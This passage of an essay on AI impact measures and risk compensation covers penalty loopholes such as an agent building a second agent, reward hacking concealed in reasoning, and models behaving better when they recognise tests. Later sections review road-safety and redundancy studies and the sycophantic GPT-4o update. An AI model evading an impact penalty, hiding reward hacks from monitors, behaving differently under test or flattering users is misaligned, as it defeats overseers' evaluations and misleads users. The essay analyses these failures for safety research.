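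Armstrong then lets the robot build a second robot from materials in the corridor. While building, the first robot stays two moves from a teleporter, so it incurs no penalty. It then does nothing, which has zero penalty by definition. The second robot goes straight to a teleporter and then to the blue button. The measured change is zero throughout, although the corridor now contains a very powerful machine. Tests in a corridor without building materials would not have revealed this problem.

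The loophole exists because the penalty measures the abilities of one particular agent. Turner agreed that the problem was important, and called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open challenge for impact measurement. One of Turner's repairs replaces the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal, reasoning that an agent cannot secretly become better at what the penalty tracks. Armstrong answered that the comparison with doing nothing still left a loophole involving a second agent. Turner nevertheless expected a solution, because people had repeatedly declared AUP doomed over problems that better design then solved. That record is encouraging, but it also means that several earlier versions looked sound until somebody thought of the right objection.

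Some harms might not involve an unusually large impact. Paul Christiano, whom Turner quotes, expected people to gradually lose their ability to steer the world as they came to rely on AI to cope with ever faster change. He asked in what sense such an outcome involves more impact than the behaviour people intended. An impact penalty on any single agent might work as designed while people lose control in this way.

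### Safe for which uses

Dai's other objection would apply even if the mathematics were sound. As Dai saw it, AUP aims to prevent only catastrophic side effects, so a system that relied on AUP alone for safety could still do serious damage short of a catastrophe. That might be acceptable in work to reduce the risk of human extinction, but not in a system that invents a better widget or helps one person get ahead.

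Dai observed that writers on AI safety do not always make clear whether they aim for AI that is "safe for general use" or only safe for a few vital purposes. This can confuse strategists and policymakers as well as researchers. For example, a company might read an accurate report that a measure prevents catastrophe and then sell the system for general use.

Turner's main reply to the objections about complexity was that AUP does not have to track everything people value. Power helps with almost any goal, even a pointless one about the positions of air molecules. A penalty on changes in an agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals might therefore apply to a gain in power whatever those goals were. Turner estimated an 85% chance that an ideal version of AUP would prevent catastrophe, assuming that catastrophes come from agents seeking power.

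But Turner also thought there was a decent chance that no simple, airtight formula would match the ideal, and was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced systems. Competition would tempt people to cut corners, and a single developer who set the penalty too low or discarded it could undo everyone else's precautions. Turner valued the research mostly because it helped people think clearly about power and side effects.

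These arguments show that the known formulas have loopholes, but not how often a trained system would find one. Nobody has tried AUP on a system capable enough to show this. Developers have, however, seen other measures distort the evidence that people use to judge them.

### When a measure changes the evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking, earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google analysed a training run in which the process that scored the model could also see this reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

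The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that training on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run.

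Suppose the model began with 100 hacks in some fixed number of solutions, and the associated features track the true number. The total would have risen to 126 by the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks from about 11 to about 46. Anyone judging by the wording of the reasoning would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half.

A measure can also look better than it is if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception, published a study of training models not to take covert actions (secretly breaking rules or withholding information). The trained models took fewer covert actions in the tests, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests, and might not carry over to ordinary use.

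*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war in various scenarios. Adding one sentence that told the model it was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average willingness by 13.43 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and willingness fell in all 20 models. The scenarios were hypothetical, and a model that merely suspects a test may react less strongly. Even so, an evaluator who saw only the scores from the announced test would have overestimated how peaceful the models were without the announcement.

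### What a passed test is worth

The value of a pass depends heavily on how often a broken measure would pass as well. Bayes' rule, which gives the right change in a probability when new evidence arrives, puts it like this:

P(works | pass) = P(works) × P(pass | works) / [P(works) × P(pass | works) + P(broken) × P(pass | broken)]

Suppose the developers initially give their measure a 0.3 chance of working where it matters, and that a working measure passes the test 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 such measures, 300 would work, and 285 of those would pass. If a broken measure passes 60% of the time, 420 of the 700 broken ones would pass too. Only 285 of the 705 measures that pass would work, so a pass raises confidence from 0.3 to about 0.40. On a harder test that working measures still pass 95% of the time but broken ones pass only 5% of the time, 35 broken ones would pass, and a pass would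 raise confidence to about 0.89.

| Chance that a broken measure passes | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.30 |

In the last row, the pass is worth nothing, because working and broken measures pass equally often.

Ordinary trials can easily be as weak as the 60% test. Suppose a measure passes its trial if it is used for six months without an accident, and a broken measure lets through an average of one accident a year, at random times. The chance that the broken measure passes is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. The trial would have to last three years for that chance to fall to 0.05. If the accident that matters happens on average only once a century, a broken measure passes the six-month trial 99.5% of the time.

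Repeating an easy test helps if the results are independent. It takes seven independent passes on the 60% test to give more confidence than one pass on the 5% test. But a measure that fails only when an agent can build another agent will pass every test in which the agent has nothing to build with. The six passes after the first provide no further evidence against this fault.

A failure is much more informative than a pass. On the 60% test, a pass raises confidence only from 0.3 to about 0.4, whereas a failure lowers it to about 0.05.

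### Warnings that never come

People can learn from small accidents in everyday use, so a measure that prevents them also removes evidence that large accidents are possible. Suppose an unprotected agent would cause 20 small accidents a year, enough to make its developers look for the reason. If a measure cuts this to one a year, there is a 61% chance of no accident in a given six months. Developers who release a more capable version every six months would usually do so without having seen an accident in the current one. A similar pattern in flood control is called the levee effect. Levees stop the small floods, and people build more behind them.

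Guest and colleagues' argument about Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, concerns this kind of loss. It depends on their claim that the training Microsoft left out might not have worked on more capable systems. If that training would have worked on them, Sydney's behaviour exaggerated the danger from later systems, and preventing it would not have deprived the public of a useful warning.

People also have to draw the right lesson from a warning. In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after internet trolls got it to post abusive messages. That embarrassing public failure did not ensure that Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in 2023, would behave well, although Sydney's faults lay more in the system itself than in deliberate misuse by users.

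There is a strong case against allowing small harms for the sake of the evidence they provide. The people harmed have not agreed to serve as a warning, and someone whose AI agent deletes their inbox loses the messages whether or not a developer learns from it. Small accidents may also have different causes from large ones, and if so, fixing them teaches developers little about catastrophes.

Developers can often learn that an agent would cause damage without letting it do so. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high impact score as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of penalising the agent directly. Software that blocks an agent from breaking a vase can also record the attempt, so developers still learn what the agent would have done. A penalty during training may leave no such record, because the trained agent no longer attempts the action. Developers then have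 to search for the failure, for example by building model organisms, which are AI systems deliberately made to show a dangerous fault in the lab.

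## What people do when other safety devices are introduced

The argument's third premise is that people drop or weaken other safeguards because a new measure appears to work. Researchers have studied this for decades with cars, medicine bottles and other products, mostly by asking whether people take more risk once they have better protection. Driving slowly is a safeguard, so a motorist who drives faster after getting better brakes has weakened an existing safeguard.

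### Measuring the offset

In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), the traffic researcher Leonard Evans relates the benefit that engineers expect from a device to the benefit that people actually get. The formula is equivalent to this:

actual reduction in harm = (1 − k) × expected reduction in harm

The expected reduction is what would happen if nobody changed their behaviour, and k, the offset, is the share of that reduction lost because people do. Suppose a new device should prevent 100 deaths a year. It prevents all 100 if k is 0, 70 if k is 0.3, and none if k is 1. If k is 1.5, 50 more people die each year than before. The third premise is true whenever k is above 0, but the fourth, that people lose more protection than they gain, is true only if k is above 1.

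In a 1976 experiment that Evans describes, drivers waited at a junction closed to the public and pulled out in front of an oncoming car at the last moment they found acceptable. The experimenters could change how fast the waiting car accelerated. The higher setting gave drivers another half-second of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, so they used up about three-quarters of the extra margin.

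Theorists disagree about how large k should be. The economist Sam Peltzman reasoned that a safer car makes fast driving less dangerous for the driver, so drivers will do more of it, but his theory does not predict how much more. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust their behaviour until the risk they feel matches the risk they are willing to accept. Under this theory, k would be close to 1 for any device that does not change how much risk people are willing to accept.

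Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, gives Sweden's 1967 switch to driving on the right as the usual example. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, apparently because drivers felt less safe and took more care, but accident rates returned to their old level within a year. This is good evidence that people respond to how dangerous a road feels, but much weaker evidence that they cancel out every safety improvement.

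### Car safety rules and seat belts

In the 1960s, American regulators made seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and several other features compulsory in new cars. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) used accident figures from before the rules to project how many people would later have died without them, allowing for factors such as alcohol, income and the number of young drivers. Actual deaths were no lower than the projection. Drivers made up a smaller share of the deaths and pedestrians a larger one, and there were more accidents that damaged property. Peltzman found this broadly consistent with drivers taking more risk.

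This would be a full offset, but the result depends on the projection. If the model predicts 50,000 deaths without the rules and 50,000 people die with them, the rules seem useless. But if 55,000 people would really have died without the rules, they saved 5,000 lives.

Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) contrasted Peltzman's conclusion with several studies that found belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Robertson's *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used detailed records of 236,000 vehicles instead of national trends. After allowing for each vehicle's type and age, Robertson found that regulated cars had far fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts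 more. Robertson estimated the total reduction at about 37,000 deaths.

Vrolix reports that in 1984 Crandall and Graham extended the data to 1981 and added variables Peltzman had left out, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found signs of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars.

Seat-belt laws allow a better comparison, because American states passed them at different times. Evans and Graham studied all 50 states from 1975 to 1987 and found about 8% fewer deaths among car occupants. Deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists in states where police could fine someone for not wearing a belt only after stopping the car for another offence. In Britain, where a law took effect in 1983, Harvey and Durbin found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians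 and 13.4% more among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin were cautious about the cause because other things could have changed at the same time.

Even increases of this size usually offset only part of the benefit. In a hypothetical country where 800 car occupants and 200 other road users die each year, an 8% fall in deaths in the first group would save 64 lives and a 10% rise in the second would add 20 deaths, so k is about 0.3. Deaths outside cars would have to rise by 32% to cancel the law's benefit.

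Later work casts doubt on these increases. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), found that belt use reduced deaths and found no significant support for risk compensation. Anderson, Liang and Sabia, in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022), reproduced those results, added 22 years of data and used a newer statistical method suited to laws whose effects vary between states and over time. Laws that let police stop a car for a belt offence alone were associated with a 5 to 9% fall in occupant deaths. In the main analyses, deaths outside cars did not clearly change. But when Anderson and colleagues gave more populous states more weight, three of four versions of the analysis showed a rise in deaths outside cars after states with a weaker law strengthened it.

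Deaths outside cars are also an incomplete test, because a belted driver who speeds may kill only the people in the car. Such driving would reduce the benefit of belts to occupants, and Cohen and Einav did find a smaller benefit than the official American estimate. But the drivers most likely to crash may also be the last to start wearing belts, which would make belt laws less effective even if nobody drove differently. Leonard Evans allowed for this and estimated k for belts to be between −0.2 and 0.1. A negative value would mean that drivers take more care with a belt on, perhaps because fastening it reminds them that they could crash.

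### Better brakes and painted crossings

Drivers seem to respond more to equipment that changes how a car handles. In a Swedish study that Leonard Evans reviews, drivers with studded tyres took a bend faster than drivers without them, but still had a larger margin before skidding. In Munich, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. By an earlier estimate, such brakes could prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes. Drivers with the brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no change in the total. Evans still counts the safety benefit as only partly offset, because the additional crashes were less severe than the ones prevented.

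Evans's clearest case of behavior changes outweighing the benefit of a safety measure is painted pedestrian crossings. Over five years, cars hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crossings and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. Even after adjusting for the greater number of people using the painted crossings, a pedestrian was about twice as likely to be hit there. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safe, while drivers took no more care than before. However, a city may paint the crossings that are already most dangerous, and adjusting for the number of pedestrians does not correct for that.

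### Medicine bottles and the lulling effect

In 1972, American regulators began to require aspirin bottles to have caps that small children could not easily open. W. Kip Viscusi, the economist who introduced the term "lulling effect" in 1984, compared child poisonings before and after the rule. Aspirin poisonings did not fall significantly, and poisonings from painkillers as a group rose. Viscusi argued that some parents left the awkward caps off, while others became less careful about where they kept medicines because they believed the bottles were childproof. He argued that this carelessness extended to products without the caps.

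*Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, 1985) looked at American product safety rules more widely and found no clear evidence of a significant benefit. Any benefit was too small to estimate reliably.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees such rules, reached a very different conclusion about the caps. In *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, its staff estimate that child-resistant packaging for aspirin and prescription medicines saved about 700 children from the early 1970s on, after allowing for the general fall in accidental deaths among children and changes in how much medicine people used. The agency has an interest in a favourable result, but both findings may be correct, because Viscusi counted poisonings and the agency counted deaths. A cap that slows a child down could reduce the amount each child swallows without changing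 the number of poisonings.

Viscusi's explanation is also an inference. Poisoning figures can show that something changed after 1972, but parents becoming less careful is only one possible reason. The possibility of a spillover still matters for any partial safety measure. Parents who trust the cap on one bottle may stop locking the cabinet, leaving their children less protected from everything else in it.

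### Helmets and masks

Opponents of compulsory bicycle helmets often argue that cyclists who wear one ride more dangerously. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviews 23 relevant studies found by searching five research databases. Eighteen did not support the argument, three had mixed results, and two supported it. In ten of the studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than those without.

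The main weakness of this evidence is that careful people may be more likely to wear a helmet. Only three of the 23 studies observed the same cyclists with and without one, and none supported risk compensation, though the interpretation of one is debatable. In that study, cyclists who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, while those who were not used to helmets rode at the same speed either way. Esmaeilikia and colleagues say that slowing down without a helmet does not show that putting one on makes people speed up. That is correct for a first-time wearer, but regular wearers might have learned to ride faster over several years, which a short experiment could not detect. *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (Radun, Radun and colleagues, 2018) also criticises other researchers for citing a helmet experiment uncritically.

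The two supportive studies came from the same laboratory. One found that drivers left slightly less room when passing a cyclist who wore a helmet. A reanalysis co-written by Jake Olivier, who also worked on the 2019 review, found that the difference disappeared when the only measure was whether drivers had left at least a metre. If the effect is real, one person's protection can make other people less careful. In the other study, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), participants wore an eye tracker fixed to either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those wearing the helmet took more risk in a computer task, although the helmet could not protect them from anything there. It is doubtful that this result applies to cycling in traffic.

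Some research does link safety devices to riskier behavior. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, a study of Israeli police records, cites findings that men, but not women, cycled faster with a helmet and that motorcyclists with helmets tended to speed.

Early research in the COVID-19 pandemic found the opposite of compensation with face masks. People who wore a mask outdoors where nobody required it also kept a greater distance from others (COSSA, 2023). Again, cautious people may have done both. The same article describes delivery drivers at two stores who had to stop completely at junctions at least 80% of the time. Only one store's drivers had helped set this target. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped set it also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. One precaution may therefore encourage others when people feel they have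 chosen it.

### Building behind levees

Flood protection affects where people live as well as how they behave. In the 1940s the geographer Gilbert White drew attention to what later writers called the levee effect. People build more on land protected by a levee, so a flood that overtops it can do far more damage than it would have done before the levee was built.

A hypothetical town shows how the three outcomes differ. Without a levee, the town has 100 houses on its flood plain and a 5% chance each year of a flood that destroys them all. That is an average loss of five houses a year. A levee cuts the chance of a flood to 0.5%.

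| Houses behind the levee | Average loss per year | Offset (k) | Loss in one flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 houses | 0 | 100 houses |
| 400 | 2 houses | 0.33 | 400 houses |
| 1,000 | 5 houses | 1 | 1,000 houses |
| 1,500 | 7.5 houses | 1.56 | 1,500 houses |

With 400 houses, the levee still prevents more than half of the average loss, but a single flood is four times as destructive as before. The average is the wrong measure for a town that could not recover from losing 400 houses. People do get a place to live in return for the extra risk, and some would have built there without a levee. Towns often build levees where they expect to grow, so it is hard to tell how much of the later building a levee caused.

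### When people compensate

Partial offset is the most common finding across these studies, and the stronger evidence on seat belts and helmets suggests that the offset is often small or zero. A more than full offset is rare. Belt laws have gone on saving lives for decades, which is clearly evidence against Wilde's prediction of a nearly complete offset in every case.

In a lecture published in 2000, the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund reviewed the debate and gave four conditions for compensation. People must notice the measure, be affected by it, have a reason to change their behaviour, and be free to change it. By "affected", Hedlund means that the measure makes a task easier or harder, or changes how safe people feel. The table compares the first three conditions with the studies.

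| Measure | Noticed? | Effect on the person | Possible gain from more risk | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beams inside car doors | rarely | none | time | close to none expected |
| Seat belt | yes | small | time | little or none |
| Bicycle helmet | yes | small | time | little or none |
| Studded tyres | yes | better grip | time | partial |
| Anti-lock brakes | yes | better control | time, and fares for taxi drivers | partial |
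| Child-resistant cap | yes | bottle harder to open | convenience | disputed |
| Painted crossing | yes | feels safer | shorter wait | more than full |

The conditions fit fairly well, and the size of the effect on the person distinguishes seat belts from brakes. But the table is a weak test, because that effect is easy to judge once we know how people behaved. It also doesn't test the fourth condition, since drivers, cyclists and parents were all largely free to act as they liked.

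A more specific rule is that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make accidents less harmful. Vrolix cites several studies that support it, including one that found more compensation for anti-lock brakes than for airbags. Drivers notice better brakes in everyday driving but notice what an airbag does only in a crash. An impact measure is more like brakes, since it is supposed to prevent the damage. Developers may also notice its effects regularly, through fewer incidents and fewer approval requests.

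### Redundancy in organisations

An impact measure is usually added to an organisation's existing safety measures, and the addition can cause new problems. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could make the sites less secure and described three ways in which redundancy, the use of several components for the same job, can backfire.

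A new component can introduce a common-cause failure. Each additional aircraft engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. In a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes, Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures disable all the engines. Suppose also that each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a flight, and that the plane can fly on one. For n engines, the chance of losing them all is:

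1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ + 0.006ⁿ

The first two terms give the chance that at least one engine destroys the rest, and the last gives the chance that every engine fails separately. The total is 1.00% for one engine, 0.80% for two and 1.20% for three, so a second engine makes the plane safer, but a third makes it less safe than it was with one. Sagan notes that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it decided to give the 777 two engines.

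The second way is shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the work. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects this is why more than 100 reviewers missed that switches on NASA's Genesis spacecraft were upside down. A single case cannot show that fewer reviewers would have done better.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objected that nobody had public data on how strong the effect is. If each new guard instead takes away 15% of the effectiveness that the others still have, or only 5%, the result is quite different:

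| Guards | Sagan's model | Each loses 15% of what remains | Each loses 5% of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The percentages give the chance that at least one guard stops the attack. Bunn thought Sagan's version less plausible, because many sites use large guard forces and the people who run them evidently do not expect protection to collapse at six guards. Extra guards can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. Bunn recommended measuring these effects with mock attacks, since theory alone could not settle the matter.

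The third way is overcompensation, in which an organisation uses better protection as a reason to work in more dangerous conditions. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after an unusually cold night. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket, the second as a backup for the first. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster, worried that cold would make the first ring seal too slowly, and the company's managers at first supported delaying the launch. According to Sagan, all four senior managers changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and both failed.

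The *Challenger* case is similar to the argument about impact measures. The managers gave up waiting for warmer weather, a safeguard that would have worked, because they trusted a second ring that did not work in the cold. Other accounts emphasize political pressure to launch or NASA's rules for deciding which risks were acceptable, and these causes could easily have acted together. Nobody can know whether the managers would have waited if the joint had contained only one ring.

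Sagan also says that childproof aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. Viscusi's findings were more mixed, since aspirin poisonings themselves did not change significantly.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three mechanisms in a model of a guarded site. Adding guards could be counterproductive if some secretly worked for the attackers, which is a form of common-cause failure. Shirking wasted money and made that problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security below its starting point, but it left the site more vulnerable to a common-cause failure. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Ghaffarzadegan used a simulation partly because real data on security are hard to get. The results match the *Challenger* case, in which trust in the backup was harmless until the cold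 affected both rings.

Statistical evidence about workplaces is scarcer. Klick and Stratmann (2003), in *Offsetting Behavior in the Workplace*, compared safety inspections and deaths at work across American states and industries in the 1990s. Inspectors tend to visit the most dangerous workplaces, so Klick and Stratmann used a statistical technique meant to separate the effect of inspections from the reasons for them. They still found that more inspections led to more deaths, which would mean that less careful behavior more than cancelled out the benefit of inspections. The result depends on whether the technique worked, and state-level death rates cannot show whether managers or workers became less careful.

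### Losing a layer without noticing

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied industrial accidents, pointed out in 1997 that when a system has several layers of protection, the loss of one usually has no visible effect. The other layers still prevent accidents, so the people responsible see lower costs and no harm. Ghaffarzadegan lists a similar disadvantage of redundancy, which is that a failed component is hard to detect while the whole system still works.

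Suppose a company has three independent safeguards that each miss one harmful action in ten, and that ten harmful actions a year reach them. An accident will happen about once a century. If a manager removes one safeguard, the rate rises to once a decade, but the first year still has a 90% chance of passing without an accident. The manager will probably conclude that the safeguard was unnecessary. In Rasmussen's account, several people may make such decisions separately under pressure to save money, and each decision is safe only if the others have left their safeguards in place.

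Adding a safety measure makes these losses harder to notice. If an impact measure blocks most harmful actions before they reach a human reviewer, the reviewer finds very little, which looks like a reason to stop paying for review. Drivers do not face quite the same problem, because those who brake later at every junction have near misses to learn from.

### From drivers to firms

Some differences between drivers and firms increase the offset, and others reduce it. A driver who takes more risk may die in the crash, while a firm can pass much of the harm to customers or the public, so it has more reason to take extra risk when a safety measure is added. A firm can remove a safeguard completely by cutting a budget or skipping a test, whereas drivers mostly adjust their speed and attention gradually. Firms also rely partly on reports to make decisions, so they may react strongly to a measure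 even if nobody can feel it working.

But firms, unlike a tired driver, can employ specialists to look for hidden faults, write down which safeguards must stay, and have an outsider check that they are still in use. Regulators can also limit a firm's freedom to drop a safeguard. That freedom is Hedlund's fourth condition, the one the road studies hardly test.

Evidence about patients has similar limits as a guide to how firms behave. *Give PrEP a chance*, a 2019 paper on drugs that prevent HIV infection, distinguishes risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected, from disinhibition, in which someone, such as a drunk person, stops caring about risk. Only risk compensation resembles a management decision, but a firm's decision involves several people with different incentives, whereas a patient makes a private choice about their own body.

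The road and helmet studies are therefore good evidence that new safeguards don't automatically lose their benefit to riskier behaviour, but poor evidence of how many other precautions an engineering firm will give up. Traffic researchers can count thousands of deaths a year and detect a change of a few per cent. A firm whose worst accident happens once in decades could offset much of a new measure's benefit for years without anyone being able to detect it from accidents. Counting the tests, reviewers and access limits that remain after the firm adopts the measure would reveal the change much sooner.

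## When AI developers and users drop safeguards

Outsiders can rarely count an AI company's safeguards before and after it adopts a new one. Most evidence about displacement in AI therefore comes from cases where something went wrong or a company announced a change, and someone explained the decision. These cases are a biased sample, because investigators seldom examine a developer that drops a safeguard without an accident. None of the four cases below involves an impact measure, but in each of them people gave up a safeguard, overruled it or announced that they would relax it.

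### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicyclist and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The operator in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact.

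Two safeguards that might have saved the woman were missing. The car, a Volvo, came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The factory braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track with a dummy. Uber's system was less capable in an emergency. It delayed hard braking for a second in case of a false alarm, and if it could no longer prevent a crash after that, it would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

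Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that Uber had switched off Volvo's factory braking because it conflicted with Uber's own system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that Uber thought its own system made the factory braking unnecessary. Keeping both would have taken extra engineering, which Uber did after the crash. By the time its cars returned to public roads in December 2018, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority.

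The other missing safeguard was a second operator. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which it said allowed it to run more test cars. This is closer to displacement, because the tablet took over much of the second operator's official job but could not watch the road or discourage a colleague from picking up a phone. The remaining operator also had to look away from the road to use it. There is no evidence that anyone at Uber felt safer because of the tablet, but it made the second operator look redundant by making recording easier.

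The lulling effect better explains the operator's own behaviour. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Over the previous year and a half, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, so operators had little experience of the cars causing harm. However, the NTSB inferred complacency from general research on automation, and a bored employee may watch television without having any opinion about the car's safety.

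Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. In the few checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Managers therefore had some evidence that a lone operator might not be watching. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

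### Good test results and uneasy testers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains OpenAI's decision to release the update.

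The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests of model behaviour and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users get a new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release said that this one's behaviour felt slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

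The causal link is unusually clear here because the company itself says that good results outweighed the warning. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought this was the biggest mistake of the episode. However, the case supports only part of the argument about displacement, because the testers kept their role and the good results came from product tests, not from a new safety measure. It shows that a company may trust figures over a safeguard that cannot produce any, and a low side-effect score could influence a release decision in the same way.

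The figures were also less independent of the training than they seemed, because the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so a model trained on their approval may learn to flatter, and an A/B test that measures approval may then count the flattery as an improvement. This is a common-cause failure, since the same preference can skew both the training and the test. The testers' impressions were valuable because they did not depend on those ratings.

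OpenAI also believes that the new training signals together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, the company weakened a safeguard without deciding to, by adding signals that each looked beneficial.

OpenAI responded by promising to include tests for sycophancy in its release process, and to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests look good. Before this, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress. Outsiders can see that OpenAI announced the new rule, but they have a harder time checking whether the company has kept to it under pressure.

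### Altman's statement on mental health

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to stating the argument's third premise as company policy. In a post on 14 October 2025, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health. He said the company had since mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". From about December, it would also allow erotica for adults who had verified their age.

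Relaxing a restriction can be reasonable, such as when a developer replaces a broad restriction imposed in a hurry with a more precise protection that works better. Altman also had some basis for his confidence. According to the MIT Media Lab's page *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an MIT laboratory found that a newer model did significantly better in simulated mental-health crises. But simulated conversations may not reveal what happens when a vulnerable person talks to a chatbot for months.

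According to the same account, OpenAI was slow to adopt a safeguard for heavy users. Based on a study of such users, safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company set the idea aside for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised Altman's claim in a New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Adler argued that a company hoping to control far more powerful systems must first show that it can manage today's simpler risks. Harm to mental health is visible and measurable, whereas a future system might hide its dangers. On this view, OpenAI should have shown the public that the new tools worked before relying on them.

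Two facts reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) complicate the case. First, rivals including Elon Musk's company xAI already offered more explicit content, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to follow, and the explanation Altman gave in public may not have been the main reason for the plan. Second, Altman told critics that OpenAI was not dropping its mental-health protections. If that was right, the new tools would have replaced only the general restrictions.

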